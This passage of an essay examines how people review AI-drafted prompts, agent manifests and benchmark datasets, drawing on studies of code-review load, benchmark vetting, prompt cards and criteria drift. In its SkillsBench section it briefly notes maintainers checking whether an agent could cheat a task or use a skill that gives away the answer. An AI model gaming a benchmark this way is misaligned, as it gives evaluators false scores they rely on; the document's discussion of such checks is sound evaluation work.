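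Wang and colleagues acknowledge that users may have overrated filters they had worked on. But the test may also have missed a real benefit, because users labelled the test comments before they refined their filters, and some then changed their minds. One realized that his filter shouldn't catch a comment he had labelled as one to catch. A filter that matches a user's later view can score worse against the earlier labels. With 16 people and 100 test comments each, the study could also have been too small to detect a modest improvement.

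Nothing in the experiment suggests that this method produces more accurate prompts, and users found the work mentally demanding. But the results do suggest that people understand a prompt better if they have chosen the changes. That could make later review easier, though Wang and colleagues didn't test whether users then caught more errors. The refund agent's owner might notice, while working through a late delivery, that she has never decided when the 30 days start.

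### Fixed checks and written records

Teams that review many artifacts can set rules for what a draft must pass before a person spends time on it. For SkillsBench, each submission had to get through four automated checks:

1. The required files are present and in the right format.
2. The reference solution passes every test.
3. The instructions are human-written, according to an AI-text detector and a person.
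4. The skill doesn't give away the answer, for example by containing values or commands specific to that task.

A maintainer then spent at least 30 minutes on each submission that passed, checking whether the data and scenario were realistic, whether an expert would solve the task the same way, whether the skill was free of errors and useful for other tasks, and whether an agent could cheat. Li and colleagues kept 87 tasks from the 400 submissions.

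This division of labour makes sense because programs are good at finding a missing file or a copied value, while a person is better at judging whether a task is realistic. But the second check shows only that one solution passes. The tests may still reject other correct solutions, as happened in SWE-bench Verified and in SkillsBench's own 3D-scan task. Li and colleagues report how many tasks passed the process, but not what share of faulty tasks it caught. They could have measured that share by submitting some tasks with known faults.

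Review also has to continue after a dataset is in use. In April 2026, MLCommons, a consortium that runs AI benchmarks, described a plan to maintain AILuminate, a safety test whose first version contains 24,000 prompts written by people. MLCommons would measure how well each prompt still distinguishes between models, replace prompts that have become uninformative and check that the set still covers all 12 kinds of hazard. It would also record who wrote each prompt, when, by what method and why it was included.

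MLCommons proposes to track "ground truth density", the share of test prompts that qualified people have validated, for each kind of hazard. Prompts that a judge model can't score confidently would go to human reviewers. As with EpiQAL, a confident mistake would not trigger that review. A high density doesn't guarantee good review, because it measures how many prompts people checked, not how many errors they caught. MLCommons is still building the first parts of the system, so there are no results yet.

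Prompts can have a similar record. *What You Prompt Is What You Get* (Caut, Zenebe and colleagues, 2026) proposes a *prompt card*, a structured document that accompanies a prompt. It names the exact model version and the intended use, describes the data and any examples in the prompt, and explains how the prompt is put together. It also covers evaluation, data security, ethical questions and known limitations. One card, for a prompt that turns football statistics into descriptions of players, rules out use in professional scouting, partly because the data come from the 2017–18 season.

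A card for the refund agent could record that the 30 days start on delivery, that the owner decided this herself, and that she did so because parcels often take a week. A later reviewer could then recognize "within 30 days of purchase" as a mistake, and would know to reconsider the rule if deliveries became faster. Most of the directives in Zarzycki's census of manifests give no such reason. Caut and colleagues illustrate the cards with three applications but don't test whether reviewers find more errors with a card. The owner would have to supply the reasons herself, because a model that fills in the card could give a plausible reason for a decision she never made.

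## How does the work divide when drafting is cheap and review is not?

The owner of the kitchenware shop has one prompt and one manifest, so she can spend an evening on each. A company that runs refund agents for hundreds of shops has a harder problem. Suppose one employee reviews all its prompts, with five hours a day for the work, and a careful review takes 30 minutes. When his colleagues wrote prompts by hand, they sent him ten a day and he could keep up. Now they draft with a language model and send him thirty. If he still spends 30 minutes on each, the queue grows by twenty prompts a day and reaches 100, or ten days' work, after five days. If he reviews all thirty each day, he has ten minutes for each.

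Returned drafts add to the reviewer's load. If he sends back a share *r* of everything he reads, and each returned draft needs another full review, the average draft takes 1/(1 − *r*) reviews. Ten new drafts a day then take just under six hours to review if he returns 15%, and just over seven if he returns 30%.

It isn't obvious whether a reviewer should read ten prompts carefully or thirty quickly. Suppose each prompt contains one error and a careful review catches 70% of errors. Ten careful reviews then catch seven errors on average, and thirty quick ones catch more if their success rate is above about 23%. A quick review could probably reach that rate for contradictions, which are visible on the page, but perhaps not for errors that appear only when the reviewer runs the prompt.

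### What happened in software companies

The best field evidence on this problem is about code. Developers usually submit their work as *pull requests*, sets of proposed changes that a colleague can review before someone merges them into the shared code.

Fiona Chen and James Stratton of Harvard University studied more than 700,000 employees at over 700 software companies between 2021 and March 2026. As TecnoAndroid's *Agenti AI di programmazione, Harvard* explains, they worked out when each company adopted AI coding tools, then compared results before and after adoption across companies that adopted at different times. UA.News' *AI agents increased code volume, not software releases* gives these results for coding agents:

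| Measure | Change after companies adopted agents |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | +30% |
| Pull requests | +23% |
| Completed tasks and larger features | No significant change |
| Average time from submission to merging | +49% |
| Share of pull requests sent back for changes | Nearly doubled |
| Comments per pull request | +35% |
| Share of employees who review code | +14% |

Hale (2026), in *AI agents are great at writing new code*, reports that the time to merge rose from 7.03 to 10.48 days. Most of that time is probably spent waiting, so the 49% increase doesn't mean reviewers spent 49% longer reading each change.

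If the 14% is a relative increase and total employment stayed the same (Chen and Stratton found no significant change), pull requests per reviewer rose by about 8% and comments per reviewer by about 46%. These rough calculations from averages suggest that each change needed more work, and that this added more to reviewers' load than the larger number of changes did.

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) analyses 196,212 pull requests and the work of 802 developers at one company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a goal of doubling merged pull requests per engineer within a year. The average active developer submitted 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026, or 2.09 times as many.

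AI may not explain all of that increase. When He and colleagues compared developers who used AI with their coworkers in the same month, they estimated a gain of 1.46 times. Even this estimate is uncertain, because developers chose when to start using the tools and how much to use them.

The company's total number of pull requests grew 3.1-fold, while the number of reviewers grew only 1.5-fold. The share of pull requests with at least one human review fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with an automated AI review rose from about 19% to about 84%. Combining the figures gives a rough picture of what people did:

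| For every 100 earlier pull requests | Earlier | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| A person reviewed it and commented | 39 | 65 |
| A person approved it without comment | 50 | 146 |
| No person reviewed it | 11 | 99 |
| Total | 100 | 310 |

People commented on more pull requests than before, but on a much smaller share of the total. The number of pull requests that no person reviewed grew about ninefold. The median reviewer's approvals without comment roughly doubled, while commented reviews stayed at about three a month. A reviewer can read a change closely and find nothing wrong, but this pattern looks more like a shortage of time than a sudden improvement in the code.

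Quality did not visibly collapse. The share of pull requests that *reverted*, or undid, earlier changes fell slightly. He and colleagues describe the share that developers merged as essentially flat, although it fell from 91% to 85%. They caution that these measures miss slow damage, such as code that becomes harder to maintain.

Both studies found that AI increased the amount of code and that human review did not keep pace. On average, the companies Chen and Stratton studied sent more changes back and took longer to merge them, whereas the company He and colleagues studied moved much of the review to machines. According to Infobae's *Aumenta el reemplazo de programadores y desarrolladores de software* (2026), AI agents took part in reviewing only 10.8% of pull requests in Chen and Stratton's sample, though 80% of the companies had some AI review tool.

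The studies don't necessarily disagree about finished work. Chen and Stratton counted completed tasks in companies' planning software. He et al. had no such data, so they could show that developers submitted more features and bug fixes but not how much those changes achieved. The company they studied also paid for unlimited AI use and had many new projects, and they treat its gains as an upper bound for the industry.

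### How a human step limits the gain

Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, found a similar gap among more than 100,000 developers on GitHub. After three generations of AI tools, coding activity had risen by 180%, but the number of projects had risen by only 50% and releases by 30%. They also found moderately more new apps in four large marketplaces, but no increase in total use.

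They estimate that the *elasticity of substitution* between AI and human effort is 0.25. This number measures how easily one can replace the other. At zero, extra AI work is useless without extra human work, and higher values mean that AI can replace people more easily. A simple version of the formula economists use for this, with equal weight on both, is

$$Y=\left(\tfrac{1}{2}A^{-3}+\tfrac{1}{2}H^{-3}\right)^{-1/3}$$

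Here *A* is AI work, *H* is human work and *Y* is output, all equal to 1 at the start. The elasticity of 0.25 gives the exponent, (0.25 − 1)/0.25 = −3. If AI work rises to 2.8 and human work stays at 1, output rises by only 24%. Even with unlimited AI work, it would rise by 26%. If AI work rose to 2.8 and human work doubled, output would rise by 127%.

The equal weights are assumed for illustration, so these percentages are not estimates for real companies. But they show why even a huge increase in drafting can add little when the human part of the work stays the same.

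Other software data mostly show the same pattern, although some come from companies that sell tools for managing software work. *The Productivity-Reliability Paradox* (2026) cites figures from one such company, Faros AI, in which teams that used a lot of AI merged 98% more pull requests and had 91% longer review times. ETN's *Tekoäly kirjoittaa koodia nopeammin kuin ihminen ehtii tarkastaa* reports a study by LinearB, another such company, in which agents' changes waited more than five times as long for review as other changes.

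Public projects often have no review queue because they don't require review. *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that most pull requests made with AI closed without an explicit review. Contributors who didn't own the code got their changes approved faster and with less scrutiny than core members did.

*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined public projects from 224 organizations that work on AI. People reviewed about 80% of pull requests that showed no trace of AI. The median gap in review rates between these and AI-written pull requests was 8.1 percentage points, but it disappeared when the analysis was weighted by contributor. The review rate was below 30% for people who ran many agents at once. Their work was already reviewed less often in early 2024, at about 50%, before such agents were in use, so AI can't explain the whole difference.

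### Would the same happen with prompts, manifests and datasets?

The pattern would carry over only if AI greatly increased the amount of text that people have to review. That is likely for evaluation datasets, since a model can write a thousand items in an afternoon and each item needs its own check. It is less likely for manifests. A project usually needs only one or two, and they grow by small additions, so the shop's owner will probably never have a backlog to review.

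A queue also forms only if someone has to review the text before an agent uses it. Manifests stored with a project's code can go through the same pull requests as the code. But a person can paste a new prompt into a settings page and save it, and Claude Code's auto memory adds notes without waiting for approval. In these cases, easier drafting would produce more unread text without making anyone wait longer, so a company that measured only delays would see no problem.

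The flat revert rate at He and colleagues' company is also less reassuring for these artifacts. When a code change breaks a program, users complain and developers undo it. A wrong answer key changes a score without breaking anything, so people may trust that score for months.

### Is review the real constraint?

In *Code review isn't your bottleneck, even with AI*, Octopus Deploy, which sells software for releasing programs, suggests testing whether review is the bottleneck by counting the changes that have passed review but haven't reached users. If many are waiting, something after review must be holding them up, such as manual testing or an approval meeting. The company says 92% of teams release changes in batches and concludes that review isn't the bottleneck for any of them.

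The test does not distinguish delay from limited capacity. Suppose a team can review 50 changes a week and releases them together every Friday. On Thursday evening, about 40 reviewed changes are waiting. Daily releases would get changes to users sooner, but the team would still release 50 a week unless it reviewed faster. The waiting changes would be good evidence for Octopus Deploy's view if their number grew from week to week, but here they are all released every Friday.

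O'Reilly's *coding was never a bottleneck* makes a stronger case for its broader argument that product decisions, design reviews, testing and compliance are what delay software. Chen and Stratton's results can't rule this out. They show that review took longer and that companies didn't complete significantly more tasks, but not that faster review would have let companies complete more.

Jellyfish, which supplied the study's data, lists other possible reasons in a post about an earlier version. Developers may have spent the time they saved on better tests, or companies may have used AI mainly for minor work. It may also be too early to see the effects.

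The main constraint on prompts may be a decision that comes before review. The shop's owner can put a new prompt into use in seconds, but however fast the review is, she still has to decide when the 30 days start.

### Five ways to divide the work

People can give AI a small or a large part of the work, and they need different abilities for each arrangement.

| Arrangement | What it asks of the person | What it suits |
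|---|---|---|
| People write, AI checks | Make every decision, then sort the critic's real findings from its false alarms | Spending limits, permissions and answer keys that set policy |
| AI drafts, people edit | Compare the draft with their own list of requirements, cut what is useless and add what is missing | Manifests and skills |
| AI drafts, people approve | Notice quickly that something is wrong | Small changes that are easy to test and undo |
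| People sample | Recognize flaws in a random selection and judge the whole batch | Large datasets of similar items |
| People set only the criteria | Say what counts as success, and keep revising it | Optimized prompts and large sets of simulated scenarios |

When people write and AI checks, they save the least drafting time, but the AI can't anchor their decisions because they have already made them. The extra drafting time is acceptable for short texts with serious consequences. The refund agent's approval rule, for example, is one sentence, and the owner could write it in a minute once she knew what she wanted.

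Editing suits manifests and skills because their most useful text is often information the model couldn't have found on its own. An editor has to be willing to delete most of a tidy draft, which is harder than correcting its wording.

Approving a draft looks much like editing it, and a busy editor can slip from editing into approving without anyone deciding on the change. This may have happened at He and colleagues' company, where approvals without comments came to far outnumber reviews with them. Approval is reasonable when a mistake will show up quickly and do little harm, but it is a poor choice for a rule that lets an agent pay out money.

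Reviewers can check just a sample of a dataset, because a few flawed items among thousands may hardly affect a score. If the sample turns out badly, they have to reject the batch or check the rest. They have to read all of a manifest, because one dangerous line matters however good the other lines are.

A company can combine these arrangements by sorting drafts before anyone reads them. In *The Code Review Bottleneck Is You*, Danjou, whose company sells software for merging code, recommends automatically merging routine updates that pass their tests and saving careful review for changes that affect behaviour or are hard to undo.

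A simple calculation can help with the sorting. Let *p* be the chance that a draft contains a serious error, *c* the chance that a reviewer catches it and *L* the loss if nobody does. Review is worth its cost when

$$p \times c \times L > \text{cost of the review}$$

Suppose a review takes ten minutes and the reviewer is paid £30 an hour, so each review costs £5. If 5% of drafts contain a serious error and the reviewer catches 70% of them, the review pays for itself when an error would cost more than about £143. A faulty approval rule can cost more than that in an afternoon, but an awkward greeting rarely will.

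The length of a change to a prompt is a bad guide to its importance. Replacing "delivery" with "purchase" in a refund rule could shorten some customers' return period by a week, while a new paragraph on tone might have almost no effect. If a company uses a model to sort changes by importance, someone should still read a random sample of those it classed as trivial.

### Why people can't write all the criteria first

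It might seem efficient for people to write down what they want and leave everything else to AI. Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues (2024), in *Who Validates the Validators?*, describe a problem with this plan. They built EvalGen, a tool that helps people create automatic graders for a model's outputs. It works as follows:

1. EvalGen helps the user generate criteria for a good output.
2. A language model writes several possible graders for the criteria. A grader may be a short program or a prompt for another model.
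3. The user grades a selection of outputs by hand.
4. EvalGen picks the graders that agree best with the user's grades.

Shankar and colleagues noticed that people changed their criteria during the third step, and called this *criteria drift*. People needed criteria to grade the outputs, but grading also helped them work out what their criteria were. Some criteria seemed to depend on the particular outputs people had seen, so nobody could have written a complete list beforehand.

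The shop's owner might start with "be friendly" and read twenty of the agent's replies. In the fifth, the agent apologizes for a late parcel and promises a 10% discount. She had no rule about discounts because she had never thought an agent might offer one. She adds a rule, then has to recheck the four replies she already approved in case one breaks it.

Criteria drift makes a single approval at the start or end of a project unreliable. An optimizer can run for hours against criteria that its user would have changed after reading ten outputs. One Promptimizer user changed his mind this way. It would be better to run a small batch, read the outputs and revise the criteria before starting the full search.

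This advice is in tension with the evidence on anchoring. Reading outputs helps people discover what they want, but it can also lead them to accept what the model happened to produce. If the owner reads twenty replies that count from the purchase date, she may start to think that is her policy.

She can't fully separate discovering what she thinks from being persuaded by the draft, but she can look for a reason that doesn't depend on the draft, such as "A discount costs me money and I didn't agree to it" rather than "That's how the replies do it." She could also ask an assistant who hasn't seen the replies to decide a few cases using her new criteria.

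### Is review becoming the central skill?

Osmani (2026) argues in *Agentic Code Review* that the hard part of software engineering is now deciding whether to trust the code, which makes review "the most leveraged skill in software right now". He adds that the right approach differs between a developer working alone on a program with no users and a team maintaining a ten-year-old application. Some practitioners quoted in *Coding With AI* (2025) want job interviews to test code review instead of, or as well as, writing code.

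The share of employees who review code has increased, which supports Osmani's view that review now matters more. It is less clear that reviewing is one general skill. In Beck and colleagues' experiment, workers caught most wrong digits but missed most errors that required understanding the emissions rules. Someone reviewing a refund prompt similarly has to know the shop's policy, consumer law and how agents use tools. An excellent code reviewer who knew none of these would still approve "within 30 days of purchase".

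Others expect machines to take over review too, with tests before release and monitoring afterwards as the main safeguards. Saoud Khalifah, who runs an AI verification company, says in IT Brew's *Why developer review requires a hybrid strategy* that a person would need weeks to review the thousands of lines an agent can change, cancelling the productivity gain. He has a commercial interest in this view, but his argument about time rests on the same arithmetic as the thirty drafts.

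The company that He and colleagues studied moved partway in this direction without a visible jump in reverted code. Chen and Stratton also think much of the bottleneck could shrink if AI writes better code that needs less manual review, though Infobae reports that their data don't yet show this improvement. Eastwood's *AI boosts worker productivity*, an article about *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, reports that the researchers likewise expect AI to deal with some of the human bottlenecks as it improves.

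Tests are a weaker safeguard for prompts and datasets because the prompt and the answer key can contain the same wrong guess. Monitoring would eventually catch some of these mistakes. Suppose the refund agent handles 1,000 requests a month and wrongly refuses 30 customers because it counts the refund window from the purchase date. If one in ten complains, the owner gets three complaints a month. She might see the pattern within a few weeks, but by then most of the affected customers will have accepted the refusal and gone elsewhere. Monitoring also doesn't help with an answer key that customers never use, because they can't complain about its errors.

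According to Danjou, AI tools can often check whether a change does what it is supposed to do, but people should decide whether to make it at all. That seems about right for prompts, though AI systems are getting better at the first task and may become useful advisers on the second. A model with access to three years of refund decisions could summarize for the owner what she has usually done, but she would still choose whether to keep doing it.

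Some items should stay human-written even if models become better writers than people, because they provide an independent check. The owner could write 40 test requests and their answers before she sees any draft, and make them inaccessible to the optimizer. If a mistaken rule affects 10% of requests and her 40 resemble real ones, there is a 98.5% chance that at least one exposes it. If the rule affects only 2% of requests, the chance falls to 55%. She would still need generated items for rare cases, even though they can be easier for models than human-written ones.

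### Do people who mostly review keep the ability to judge?

Reviewers who no longer write may gradually lose the knowledge that makes their reviews useful. Some evidence suggests this, but most of it is about people who use AI to write code, not full-time reviewers.

Scientific American reports that junior developers who rely too much on AI may find it harder to write code on their own and to understand and finish the code they generated with AI. Judy Hanwen Shen, a researcher at Anthropic, told the magazine that people should use AI to deepen their thinking, not to avoid it.

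He and colleagues cite several related studies. Martin-Lopez and colleagues link AI-generated code to weaker understanding and a weaker sense of ownership among developers. Fawzy and colleagues found that the ability to evaluate and debug AI output remains concentrated among experienced developers, and that access to AI widens the gap. In a 2026 paper, Lüders and colleagues warn of "competence debt" from long reliance on AI, but their framework is conceptual, so it can't show how common the problem is. By contrast, an experiment by Borg and colleagues found no loss of maintainability when other developers later extended code written with AI help.

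This evidence suggests a problem with the future supply of reviewers. Experienced developers learned to judge code partly by writing it and correcting their own mistakes. If beginners now start by approving drafts, companies may have fewer capable reviewers in ten years, even if today's reviewers keep their skills. The evidence doesn't establish what happens to someone who reviews prompts for five years.

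He et al. point out that code review has long spread knowledge within teams as well as finding defects. But a beginner learns more when a colleague explains why a rule is wrong than when the colleague approves it without comment. At He et al.'s company, the share of pull requests with written human comments fell from about 39% to 21%.

A company could find out whether its reviewers are losing skill by planting similar errors in the drafts they review every six months and comparing what share they catch each time. It could also have each reviewer write one prompt in ten from scratch. That would use up some of the time AI saved, and no experiment has yet shown how much writing a reviewer needs to do to stay competent.

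### Who answers for an approved artifact?

A business can't easily pass responsibility to the model that wrote its text. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a tribunal in British Columbia held the airline liable for wrong refund advice from its website's chatbot and rejected the airline's suggestion that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. The decision doesn't bind courts elsewhere, but a business would be unwise to assume it can avoid liability by blaming the prompt.

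When an agent produces code independently inside a company, the change may have no clear owner to make sure somebody reviews and approves it, according to ETN's account of the LinearB data. In the best-performing organizations, developers merged 79% of agents' pull requests within 30 days, compared with 92% of people's. In weaker organizations, they merged only 37% of agents' pull requests in that time. Missing owners may explain part of agents' lower merge rates, though agents' changes could also have been worse or less urgent.

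*Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) describes earlier research in which many AI-generated pull requests got no review. When people did take part, they often steered the agent instead of independently reviewing its code. Someone who has spent an hour steering an agent is more like an author than an independent reviewer, and may miss the agent's mistakes as easily as authors miss their own.

Putting one employee's name on every approved prompt would give each prompt an owner, but it would be unfair if the employee had ten minutes for a 30-minute job. The manager who raised the number of drafts from ten to thirty shortened the reviews and should answer for the consequences. He et al. recommend that companies set targets for the coverage and depth of review as well as for output, decide in advance which changes may go through without human review, and track the code that people no longer review.

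A prompt card, or a similar record for a manifest, could state who decided each important rule, who read the final text and who ran it. These may be three different people, which a single "approved" mark would hide. For the refund agent, an assistant could truthfully sign that he had read the prompt and tested it on 50 requests, but the line for the 30-day rule would stay blank until the owner decided when the 30 days start.
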